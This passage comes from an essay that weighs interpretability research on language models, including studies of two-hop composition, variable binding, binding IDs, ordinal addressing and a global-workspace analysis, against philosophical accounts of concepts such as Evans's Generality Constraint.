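Lu and colleagues next tested large models on two-step, or two-hop, questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only cases where the model could answer both simpler questions, here "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". They took a vector from the last token of each simpler question and used the angle between the two vectors to predict whether the model would fail the combined question. In a second task, they combined facts with languages. They took the vector for a fact from an English prompt, such as "the capital of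 Spain is", and represented Spanish with a set of perpendicular directions from ordinary Spanish text.

| Task | Model | Failure rate | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Spanish | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.326 | 0.509 |
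| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

For facts, the score did better than a random ranking in all ten languages with Llama 3.2 3B, and in 19 of 20 cases with two other models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may recall facts directly in Chinese because its training data included so much Chinese text, in which case it would not need to combine anything.

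The two-hop result depends on a correction. Activations clustered by question type, and the clusters differed in both typical interference and accuracy. Within a cluster, questions with more interference were answered wrong more often. When Lu and colleagues pooled the questions without correcting for the differences between clusters, the relationship reversed, with a correlation of +0.178 between interference and correctness. After they subtracted each cluster's average activation from its members, the correlation was −0.210. The correction is reasonable and similar to removing a format's average vector before comparing relations. But the correlation changes sign without it, so the interference score is not a simple measure of the angles in the model.

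For facts, the score also depends on more than the angle between the fact and the language. Suppose two perpendicular directions represent Spanish, and the vector for a fact lies in the plane they define. The score is 1/3 if the vector lies along one of the directions but 1.41/3, or 0.47, if it lies halfway between them, even though it is in the plane in both cases. Measuring the length of the vector's projection onto the plane would avoid this.

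Lu and colleagues emphasise that they can predict failures without running the model on the combined inputs. Computing the score doesn't require those runs, but they chose which layer to take it from by checking the model's mistakes on a tenth of those inputs. Someone without those results would have to guess which layer to use.

They also tried to predict which whole topics would be difficult in a language, and the evidence for this is weaker. They use Japanese to illustrate a strong correlation, but on facts held out from the choice of settings, its correlation was −0.26 and could easily be due to chance. The correlation was significant in five of the ten languages.

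### From prediction to cause

A correlation between overlap and failure doesn't show that overlap causes failure. A model may have seen little text about an obscure author, which could leave it with a poorly separated vector for the author and also make questions about the author harder. The frequency checks help rule out such explanations on SCAN, but Lu and colleagues could not run them on the large models. Similarity of meaning could also cause both overlap and failure, since similar tasks may have similar vectors and be easy to mix up.

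Researchers could change the angles directly by training small models on the same SCAN commands with an extra penalty that pushes apart the directions for chosen pairs of words. If overlap causes mistakes, accuracy should rise on commands that contain those pairs and stay about the same on others. As a control, they could apply the penalty to pairs that never occur in the same command. If accuracy improved just as much, the benefit would come from adding a penalty to training, not from reducing interference.

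Even a causal result would be about how reliably a network combines parts, and would leave open how it does so. A model that had memorised the answer to every two-hop question wouldn't need separate vectors for the hops, so the angle between them wouldn't matter.

### Whether models compute the intermediate step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) examined this question in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* using 18 tasks of the form *g*(*f*(*x*)). In one, *f* gives a word's antonym and *g* translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, *f* gives a film's director and *g* gives the director's birth year. Each prompt contained ten inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input.

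They measured the compositionality gap, the share of cases where the model gets each step right but the combined answer wrong. Across four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72 per cent in Llama 3 1B to 39 per cent in the 405B version. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, had a gap of 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that does not.

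The model had to infer the task from the examples as well as combine the steps, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either. When the prompt included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap sizes are out of date.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate step with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which words rank highest there. They scored each word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. When the model answered the antonym task correctly, the English antonym ranked high in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the director's name never ranked high, even when the model gave the right year.

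In 82 per cent of cases in Llama 3 3B, the highest score for an intermediate word was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Answers were often correct even when no intermediate step was visible, and across tasks the strength of the step explained only 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

The geometry of the embeddings predicted the model's method better than its accuracy. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that would lead from the embedding of any input to the output vector for its answer. The better such a vector fitted, the weaker the evidence that the model computed an intermediate step (*r*² = 0.65). Parallel differences can therefore be misleading. When one direction leads from every film to its director's birth year, the model seems to treat the whole relation as a single part and skip identifying the director, a step it would share with other questions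 about directors, even though the direction looks like the reusable parts that linear factorization describes.

The logit lens can miss an intermediate step that the model encodes in a form unlike its output vocabulary. A second decoding method gave broadly similar results, but the link to the embeddings was weaker (*r*² = 0.30).

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the intermediate word affects the answer. They took an activation from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and patched it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. Suppose the German run starts from "philosophical", whose antonym in the dataset is "practical", and the Spanish run starts from "bogus". If the activation carries the concept *practical*, the Spanish run should favour the Spanish word for "practical".

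The patch partly worked. On the paper's measure, it raised the score for the new word in Spanish by an average of 0.20. It also raised the score for the German equivalent by 0.24, so the activation also carried the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. The score for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, so the patch was much better at removing the old answer than at introducing the new one.

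This is still some of the best evidence for the kind of common cause that Evans required. The antonym that the model computes before producing a German word can also help determine a Spanish word. The film task provides no such evidence, though a person would describe both tasks as having two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the step-by-step method to generalise better to new combinations, but they did not test this.

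### Unit tests for concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) had already tried to test reuse and causal effect together. They turned some of Jerry Fodor's conditions on concepts into four pass-or-fail tests, modelled on the checks programmers write for software. Their images showed shapes in one of three layouts, with one of three outlines and either clean or fuzzy edges. Each of the 18 combinations had a made-up name, such as "dax" for smooth ovals in a horizontal row.

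They tested five vision networks, three of them already trained by other researchers on large image collections. They trained a linear classifier to label each image from the network's final activations, and linear probes to detect the separate properties.

To count as grounded, the names had to depend on the right visible properties. The networks named about 98 per cent of the images correctly. When 99 per cent of the training images in each class had the same colour, accuracy fell on images with other colours. The pretrained networks still named about 75 per cent of those images correctly, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

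The reuse test measured whether a probe trained to detect a property in some combinations could detect it in others. Probes trained on each layout with only one outline and edge scored around 75 per cent on unseen combinations, and probes trained on more varied examples scored higher.

The test of modularity was whether researchers could remove one property without damaging the rest. Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction that best separated the layouts. The layout probe's accuracy then fell close to chance, while the probes for outline and edge mostly kept working. The researchers counted all three results as passes, though the networks were less modular when the probes had been trained on fewer combinations.

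Every network failed the causal test. With layout removed, the classifier still told apart names that differ only in layout far more often than chance, when it should have been unable to. Removing more directions damaged all the properties together.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent *horizontal oval* as a unit, alongside *horizontal* and *oval*, and that the names may depend on the unit. Consistent with this, the separate properties became readable at earlier layers than the combinations. But if the networks built each combination from its parts, a layer that represented an oval as a rectangle should have led to the corresponding wrong name. In most of the networks, errors about parts rarely matched errors about names in this way before the final layer.

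A simpler explanation is that the activations encode layout more than once, and that the layout probe and the naming classifier rely on different encodings. Removing the encoding the probe uses would then leave the names unchanged. Lovering and Pavlick warn that their removal method may explain the result, because it removes only linear information and they applied it only once in the main tests.

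We can also learn less about the networks from this failure than it seems, because the classifier that produced the names was a probe the researchers had trained on the final activations. The test compared two readings of the same activations and did not intervene on how the network used them. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's patching experiment, by contrast, the model's own later layers produced the answer.

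## How models represent which property belongs to which thing

In Lovering and Pavlick's pictures, all the shapes in an image had the same outline and edges, so it never mattered which shape had which property. It does matter in a scene with a red square and a blue circle. If a network represents the scene by adding up the directions for everything in it, the result is

red + square + blue + circle

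and a blue square beside a red circle has the same sum, just as "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" do. This is the binding problem: a network has to encode which properties and roles belong to which things, as well as which ones are present. A plain sum loses more information as scenes grow. With five shapes in five colours, 120 different scenes would share one vector.

A network could keep the two scenes apart by giving every pairing its own direction, one for red squares, another for red circles and so on. Ten colours and ten shapes would then require 100 directions and, as with Evans's list speaker, nothing the network learned about red squares would carry over to red circles. The difficulty is to keep the pairings distinct while using the same red vector for every red shape.

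### Multiplying instead of adding

Smolensky's tensor products represent what fills each role in a sentence. If the sentence says that one person loves another, the roles are the agent, who loves, and the patient, who is loved. To bind a filler to its role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arrange the results in a matrix. We then add the matrices for all the pairs to represent the whole sentence.

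Let Jerry be (1, 0), Paul (0, 1), agent (1, 0) and patient (0, 1). Binding Jerry to agent gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and binding Paul to patient gives the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The complete sentences are then different:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry loves Paul | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Paul loves Jerry | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

To find out who fills a role, we take the dot product of each row with the role's vector. For the agent of the first sentence, the rows give 1 and 0, which is Jerry's vector. For the agent of the second, they give 0 and 1, which is Paul's. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. It could have a third role.)

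The role vectors need not be perpendicular. If patient were (0.6, 0.8), the first sentence would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading out the agent as before would then give (1, 0.6), which is Jerry mixed with some of Paul. Reading with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the new patient vector, would give (1, 0), which is Jerry alone.

A probe that fails when a name moves from subject to object is weak evidence that the network has no common state for that name, because tensor products can produce the same failure. Written as four numbers, Paul as agent is (0, 0, 1, 0) and Paul as patient is (0, 0, 0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so a probe for Paul that relied on the first would miss him completely in the second, even though the same Paul vector and the same operation produced both. A better test would be to learn from other names how vectors change between the two roles,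 then predict Paul's vector as patient from his vector as agent.

The method produces large representations. If each filler is a vector of 500 numbers and each role a vector of 20, the method needs a matrix of 10,000 numbers. A sentence inside another sentence, as in "Anna thinks that Jerry loves Paul", multiplies the size by 20 again.

### Tags

Transformers have a cheaper option, because they keep a separate vector for each token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), the proposal is that a model adds a kind of tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors of things that belong together. Consider a text that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" would carry matching tags, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" another matching pair. At the *k*th country *a*, the part of the activation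 that matters for answering would be

*f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

where *f*(*a*) depends only on the country and *b*(*k*) only on the tag. Asked which city Bob lives in, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Addition works here only because the tokens stay separate. If we added the role vectors to Jerry and Paul in the earlier example and then summed everything into one vector, both sentences would give (2, 2).

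Feng and Steinhardt tested the proposal mainly in LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second, and averaged the result across 500 samples. Averaging removes the effects of the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand", which should swap the tags.

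Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Guessing between the two cities would have given about 50 per cent, so the model was giving each person the other's city. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, as expected, because each name then matched its own country again. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

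The tags also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the tags with tags from other texts. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags from the same task, 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, 47 per cent with tags from short biographies and 31 per cent with random vectors, which is about the level of guessing. The swaps worked better in larger models of both families they studied. The paper also describes a question-answering task that a model solved by a different method, so tags are not the only way models bind properties to things.

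The model had trouble distinguishing nearby tags. When the researchers moved one person's tags close to the other's, accuracy dropped towards 50 per cent. Tags use few resources, but a model that has to fit many of them into a small region may start to confuse them.

### Learning to follow a chain

Transformers have no built-in mechanism for binding, so they have to learn it in training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked this learning in a small 12-layer model. They trained it on 450,000 short programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", each ending with a request for the value of one variable. To answer 8 for *z*, the model has to follow the chain back through *q* and *b* and ignore other chains in the same program. Chains can be up to four steps long.

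At first, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12 per cent right. It then learned a shortcut: give the digit on the first or second line. Long chains often start there, so accuracy jumped to 56 per cent. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99 per cent wherever the answer appeared.

To see how the trained model did this, Wu and colleagues ran each program a second time with a different digit at the start of the chain, then patched activations from that run into the original. In programs that the shortcut could not solve, the value moved along the chain from one assignment to the next over successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which is some evidence that the model reuses a component instead of learning each step separately.

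The residual stream also represented names and values separately. The researchers identified 10 directions that predicted the digit on a line and 26 that predicted the variable. Swapping only the digit directions between programs changed the answer as intended in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the directions for the variable did so in 87 per cent.

However, the model still used its shortcut when the answer was on the first line. The digit went straight to the end of the program in an early layer, and copying the activation there changed the answer over 80 per cent of the time. So two programs that bind the same variable to the same digit can reach the answer by different routes, depending on which line the answer is on. Evans asked for one state behind every use of a name, and the model does not always meet that condition, even though its accuracy is near-perfect. The account is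 also incomplete, because in some chains of four assignments the patching did not trace the value beyond the second one.

### Addresses by order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt showed that the tags in a language model do not simply encode the positions of the words. When they altered the position signals so that the two names, or the two countries, swapped places, the answers hardly changed. But a model could still assign the tags by order of appearance while it reads and ignore position when it looks them up.

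Two later experiments suggest that models count in this way. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used longer texts in which each person has several properties, such as a birthplace and a current home. They numbered the people and the relations in the order in which the text introduced them. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a regression could predict both numbers from the activation at each answer word, using only two to five directions in a middle layer. Plotted along the best two of these directions, the answers formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. Shifting an activation by one step along the relation axis made the answer for the next relation more likely and the original answer less likely.

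The other experiment studied the question instead of the answer words. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one of them. Zhou measured the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The paper defines an ordinal vector as the change in this activation from a question about the first fact to a question about the second, averaged over many lists. Zhou then added this vector to the activation for a question about the first fact in a list of new names and foods.

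If the vector represents "the second fact", the model should answer with the second food in the new list. Across all changes from one list position to another, Qwen2.5 7B did so in 84.1 per cent of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 53.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 36.2 per cent. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. Replacing the activation with the model's own activation for the other question worked at least 91.9 per cent of the time, so in Gemma and Llama the ordinal vector leaves out much of what the model uses to select a fact.

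The models seem to count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 per cent of such cases in each model, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position. Ordinal vectors chosen by name order never produced the answer that name order predicted.

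Zhou also tested sentences of the Jerry-and-Paul kind, giving the models three facts such as "Alice loves Bob" and "Carol loves David" and asking either whom Alice loves or who loves Bob. The fact's position and the role asked about together explained 82, 65 and 70 per cent of the variation in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. A sum of one vector for the position and one for the role explained nearly as much, at 77, 58 and 63 per cent. The change from asking about one role to asking about the other also pointed in much the same direction for loving, trusting, helping, visiting and paying, with average cosines of 0.77 to 0.88. This change is close to a reusable role vector, but it encodes which role a question is about and may not reflect how the model stored the fact.

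The paper concludes that models pick out the relevant fact by its place in the list, not by the name in the question. The transfer test does not support so strong a conclusion. The new lists contain none of the old names, so a vector that carried a name would have nothing to select, and only a vector that carried order could succeed. A comparison within lists that share the same names is more informative. There, the name determined the activation in early layers, but at the layers where Zhou intervened it had little effect beyond that of the fact's place. The model presumably uses the name to find the place, then uses the place to find the answer.

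The grid and the ordinal vectors are also hard to reconcile. On a grid, adding the change of person to the change of relation should change both. Zhou tested this with two people who each eat one thing and carry another. In Qwen, the sum of the two changes selected the right fact in 43.8 per cent of cases, while a vector for the joint change did so in 68.5 per cent. We would expect this if the model numbers the four facts from one to four with uneven spacing. The two studies measured different tokens and used different texts, so both could be right about what they measured.

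### Longer lists

Zhou repeated the transfer test on lists of more than four facts, using a different set of names and foods. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the ordinal vector selected the intended fact.

| Facts in the list | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.6 | 48.4 | 20.1 |
| 6 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 33.7 | 21.1 | 7.2 |

The addresses of later facts lie closer together than those of the first few, and the vectors reached them less reliably, with the first fact remaining the easiest to reach. These figures don't mean that the models themselves get two-thirds of questions about eight facts wrong. The model's own activation for the intended question still worked well at every length, so it must contain something besides a shared code for order.

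Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified the other signals in the last token's activation. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of related items. They copied the activation from one list into another, with the lists arranged so that each possible signal would lead to a different answer.

Suppose the model is reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is asked what Tim loves. With no copying, it would output "tea". The copied activation comes from a different list, in which Ann is second and loves pie, and is taken at the point where the model is asked what Ann loves. If the activation carries the position "second", the model will output "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the model will output "ale", which Ann loves in the first list. If it carries a pointer to the answer itself,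 the model will output "pie".

All three signals mattered. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list of 20, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the other answers were items close to the position it indicated. There the models relied more on the name, which the paper calls the lexical mechanism, and on the pointer, which it calls the reflexive mechanism. The pointer is needed because information flows only forwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot include information about "tea", so a model asked who loves tea cannot find Tim by looking for a vector that contains that information.

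Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula that scores each group *i* in the list:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that position, name and pointer indicate. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each favour a single group. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, so position also favours the groups next to *p*, and the width *σ* is larger in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions of Gemma 2 2B's answers scored 0.95. A rule that always picked the group at position *p* scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 scored by treating all the groups as equally likely.

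Unrelated text weakened the position signal. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The name signal weakened too. This may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

### Pictures

These binding experiments all used text, where each word has its own vector. CLIP compresses a whole picture into one vector and a whole caption into another, then compares the two. If each vector were just the sum of the properties present, "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" would get the same score for every picture, and CLIP would do no better than chance at choosing between them. For a picture of a red square and a blue circle, it could still give "a green square and a blue circle" a lower score, because nothing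 in the picture is green. A model that gives low scores to captions with absent colours, but not to captions with swapped colours, detects the properties without binding them to the right objects.

Uselis and colleagues measured additivity on pictures that each contained one main object, so their measurements can't show how often CLIP makes this mistake. The additive structure that helps with new combinations of properties in a single object loses the pairings when there are two objects. The variation that sums left unexplained in their tests could in principle encode the pairings, but only scenes with several objects could test this.

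Many newer vision-language models pass a separate vector for each patch of the picture to a language model, and these vectors could carry tags. But an object usually covers several patches, which would all need the same tag. Researchers could adapt Feng and Steinhardt's experiment by exchanging the estimated tags on the patches of a red square and a blue circle, then asking the model for the colour of the square. If the model answered "blue" but still listed both colours correctly when asked, it would be binding properties in pictures much as it does in text.

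### Whether an address is enough for Evans

Addressing things by order of mention is general in a way that the list speaker's method is not, because it doesn't depend on the content of the fact. Zhou found that, after adjusting for length, an ordinal vector from sentences about eating performed within five percentage points of the relation's own vector for owning, visiting, working and playing. Other models may use similar methods. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer, trained on an artificial task, in which some attention heads pass on position numbers and others use them to fetch a function's arguments. A model like this can keep track of a pairing it has never encountered, such as a bishop who eats a trombone.

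A cloakroom ticket is just as general, since ticket 12 can go with any coat, and an attendant can return the right coat without knowing what coats are for. The ticket number is also not part of the coat. Similarly, if we reverse the order of "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", each fact gets a new address, although the thoughts stay the same. So the address cannot be the ability used in thinking both "Bob eats the pear" and "Bob eats the apple".

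The better candidates are the parts of the activation that the address connects. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the vector for a name or a country is the same whichever tag the model adds to it. The lexical mechanism is even closer to what Evans wanted, because a state that carries "Ann" from one list picks out whatever Ann loves in another. If this is right, order of mention keeps thoughts separate, and the recombination comes from the contents. The new-name test, which Russin and colleagues liken to current machine-learning tests of generalisation, should therefore check whether the model can draw the same conclusions about a new name as about familiar ones, as well as whether it can find the new name in a list.

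Failures on long lists are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Someone who hears 20 strangers' favourite foods will mix some of them up but can still think each of the 20 thoughts. The Generality Constraint is about which thoughts a thinker can have, not how many it can keep apart at once. Confusing neighbouring items looks like a limit of memory. Errors that depended on the content would be stronger evidence against the models, for example if a model could reliably bind red to squares but not to octagons, however short the list.

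A more serious limit is that only facts in the text have an order of mention. Anna can think that the bridge is grey when nobody has mentioned its colour. The capitals task goes slightly beyond stated facts. The text never mentions Paris, yet exchanging the tags on France and Thailand changed which city the model gave, so the binding affects at least one thing that the model infers.

Researchers could extend this to relations that support different conclusions. "Jerry is married to Paul" implies that Paul is married to Jerry, but "Jerry loves Paul" doesn't imply that Paul loves Jerry. Suppose the text also includes "Anna is married to Ben", and a researcher exchanges the tags on Paul and Ben. The model should now output that Ben is married to Jerry. If both sentences use "loves" instead, it should output that Jerry loves Ben and that nothing follows about whom Ben loves. A model that only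 looks up addresses could pair Jerry with Ben in both cases, but it would need to use the relation's meaning to determine whether the relation also holds in reverse.

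## Whether these tests separate concepts from nonconceptual encoding

Suppose every experiment had succeeded, and a model used one direction for red with every object, in every format and grammatical role. An argument from that result to a concept of red would go like this:

1. The direction marks red things, and changes the model's output, in every combination.
2. It therefore represents red.
3. The model can therefore think of anything it can think about as red.
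4. The model therefore has the concept of red.

Each inference from these test results to a claim about concepts needs a defence. A direction can carry information about red and affect the output without there being a right and a wrong way to apply it. A direction is also a state of one part of the model, whereas the Generality Constraint concerns what a whole thinker can do. Even a system that combines its representations freely may have no concepts.

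### Recombination without concepts

In 2007 Elisabeth Camp argued that maps combine their parts systematically without having the structure of sentences. A cartographer can put any symbol, such as the one for a church, at any point on a map. Ten symbols and a thousand points therefore allow 10,000 placements, each of which is accurate or inaccurate. Camp wanted to show that thought need not have the structure of language, so she was not offering maps as examples of nonconceptual representation. But a satnav places symbols just as freely, and hardly anyone would say that it has the concept of a church.

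Millière and Buckner describe a model, trained on records of Othello games, that contains something like a map of the board. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they changed one square in this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. The encoding lets any square take any state, so it recombines as freely as a map does. However, later studies suggested that the model relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent method.

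Analog magnitudes are the opposite case, because they have content but do not recombine freely. Many animals can compare numbers or durations approximately, and their success depends on the ratio between the two amounts. Suppose a pigeon can tell two numbers of pecks apart only when the larger is at least a quarter more than the smaller. It can represent 8 as fewer than 10 and 9 as fewer than 12, but it can't represent 8 as fewer than 9, even though it can represent both numbers and the relation. Jacob Beck argues from failures of this kind that such states are nonconceptual, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

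The pigeon's limit comes from a format in which nearby amounts have overlapping representations. The pigeon therefore lacks the ability itself, unlike a person whose arithmetic suffers from tiredness and would improve with rest.

The addresses that language models use for facts in a list may have a similar format. Zhou found that the addresses of later facts lie closer together than those of earlier ones. If models confused the seventh and eighth facts far more often than the first and second, and confusion depended on the ratio of the positions, the addresses would behave like analog magnitudes. The names and foods that the addresses connect could still behave differently.

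Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network can contain several formats of representation, so we should not expect a single answer for the whole network. Some tokenization methods assign arbitrary labels, which share no structure with what they stand for. Elsewhere in a network, relations between states mirror relations between things in the world. On Mallory's account, such relations represent something only if some operation in the network uses them. Attention heads can use them because they compute dot products between vectors.

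When activations for coloured shapes form a parallelogram, the relations between its corners therefore represent something only if a later layer responds to them. Mallory's position also explains how one of a model's states could pass a test for concepts while another fails. But it risks fitting any mixture of results, so researchers would have to establish which state produces each answer before interpreting it.

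### From a part to a thinker

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions under which a network tacitly knows a rule. Tacit knowledge requires more than behaving as the rule describes, but less than consulting a stored statement of it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

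- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences and city names do.
- Causal systematicity: when inputs have a meaning in common, one mechanism must lead from all of them to the output. Every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is should reach "Paris" through the same mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs must share a physical property that engages the mechanism, such as a pattern of activity that occurs with all of them.

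Davies thought that networks with distributed representations failed the last condition because their representations shift with context, as in Smolensky's coffee example. If no pattern is common to every input about coffee, different inputs may engage different mechanisms.

Budding replaces this condition with a weaker one, that inputs with similar meanings lie close together in activation space. She argues that a transformer's embedding layer places them there. This is doubtful, because a token's embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding tokens. The phrases "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest iron landmark in France" begin with quite different vectors, so later layers would have to bring them together. Nearness also doesn't guarantee that the network processes two inputs in the same way, since nearby points can fall on opposite sides of a later layer's decision boundary. The case for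 tacit knowledge therefore depends on experiments that intervene on the network.

Budding relies on 2022 work by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They used a form of activation patching to trace facts to components in the middle layers, then changed the weights there so that the model gave a new location for the Eiffel Tower. The answers to paraphrases also changed, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. In one example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin generated text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. If the model worked like Evans's list speaker, the edit should have changed only the targeted sentence.

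Budding calls this evidence preliminary and reports a serious difficulty. Hase and colleagues found that editing other places worked about as well as editing where the tracing had located the fact. An edit could therefore create a new common factor instead of revealing an existing one. A better test would be to remove the supposed factor and look for Evans's pattern of loss.

Evans also required more than a common factor for one fact. The state for the Eiffel Tower would have to contribute to thoughts about its height, its age and its being for sale, as well as to several wordings of the thought that it is in Paris. Budding allows, as Evans did, that tacit knowledge may lack conceptual content, so even a complete case for tacit knowledge would be compatible with a nonconceptual reading.

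Research on infants suggests that these tests should also check whether a representation can be used in more than one task. In one experiment, babies watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. Their interest returned when the screen seemed to pass through an object behind it, so they apparently expected the hidden object to stop the screen. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke takes this as evidence of an early concept of an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reason to doubt this. If the baby's representation serves only to track objects, the baby cannot use it in thinking about anything else, so it violates the Generality Constraint however many objects it covers. Similarly, a direction that works with every object but only in one task may not be a concept.

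### Availability to the rest of the model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether some of a model's states are available for many tasks. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by measuring how a small change to an activation affects what the model may go on to write:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

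Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation at layer *l* and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in this activation affects the final layer, and E averages this effect over positions and a thousand prompts. Combining *J*ₗ with the model's output layer gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along a word's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that word now or later. The researchers call the set of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space.

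To swap one concept for another, the researchers measured how much of an activation lay along each concept's direction, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In one case, they swapped France for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. The model's answer changed to fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction.

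Because the prompt contained the word "France", a successful swap may do little more than edit that word. A second set of prompts avoids this problem by leaving the intermediate concept unnamed. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal itself. Swapping the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, random swaps within a category succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet. Swaps of the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the spider direction did not work merely by encoding the number 8.

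Most of the information a probe can detect about an intermediate concept seems to lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unnamed concepts without using their lens, then split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

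They also found that one property can have two separate roles in the same model. They gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped *Spanish* for *French*. The model then identified the language as French, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the old currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence they had inserted. The word "Spanish" was readable from the J-space in all these tasks. The model must therefore have used some other encoding of the language to continue the text.

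Philosophers draw this contrast between a belief and an inferentially insulated state, and here both occur in one network. The contrast is good evidence that some states are available well beyond a single task, but weaker evidence for the Generality Constraint, because the tests mostly covered familiar facts. A model could have learned each pairing separately, such as China with its capital and France with its old currency.

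Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the results with the theory of the brain that inspired them. On this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a limited-capacity workspace makes it available to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space provides this kind of availability. They also point out differences, such as the lack of the sustained activity that recurrent connections support in the brain. The J-space can hold about 25 active words at once, which later analyses grouped into roughly six ideas. Human working memory is usually thought to hold three or four items.

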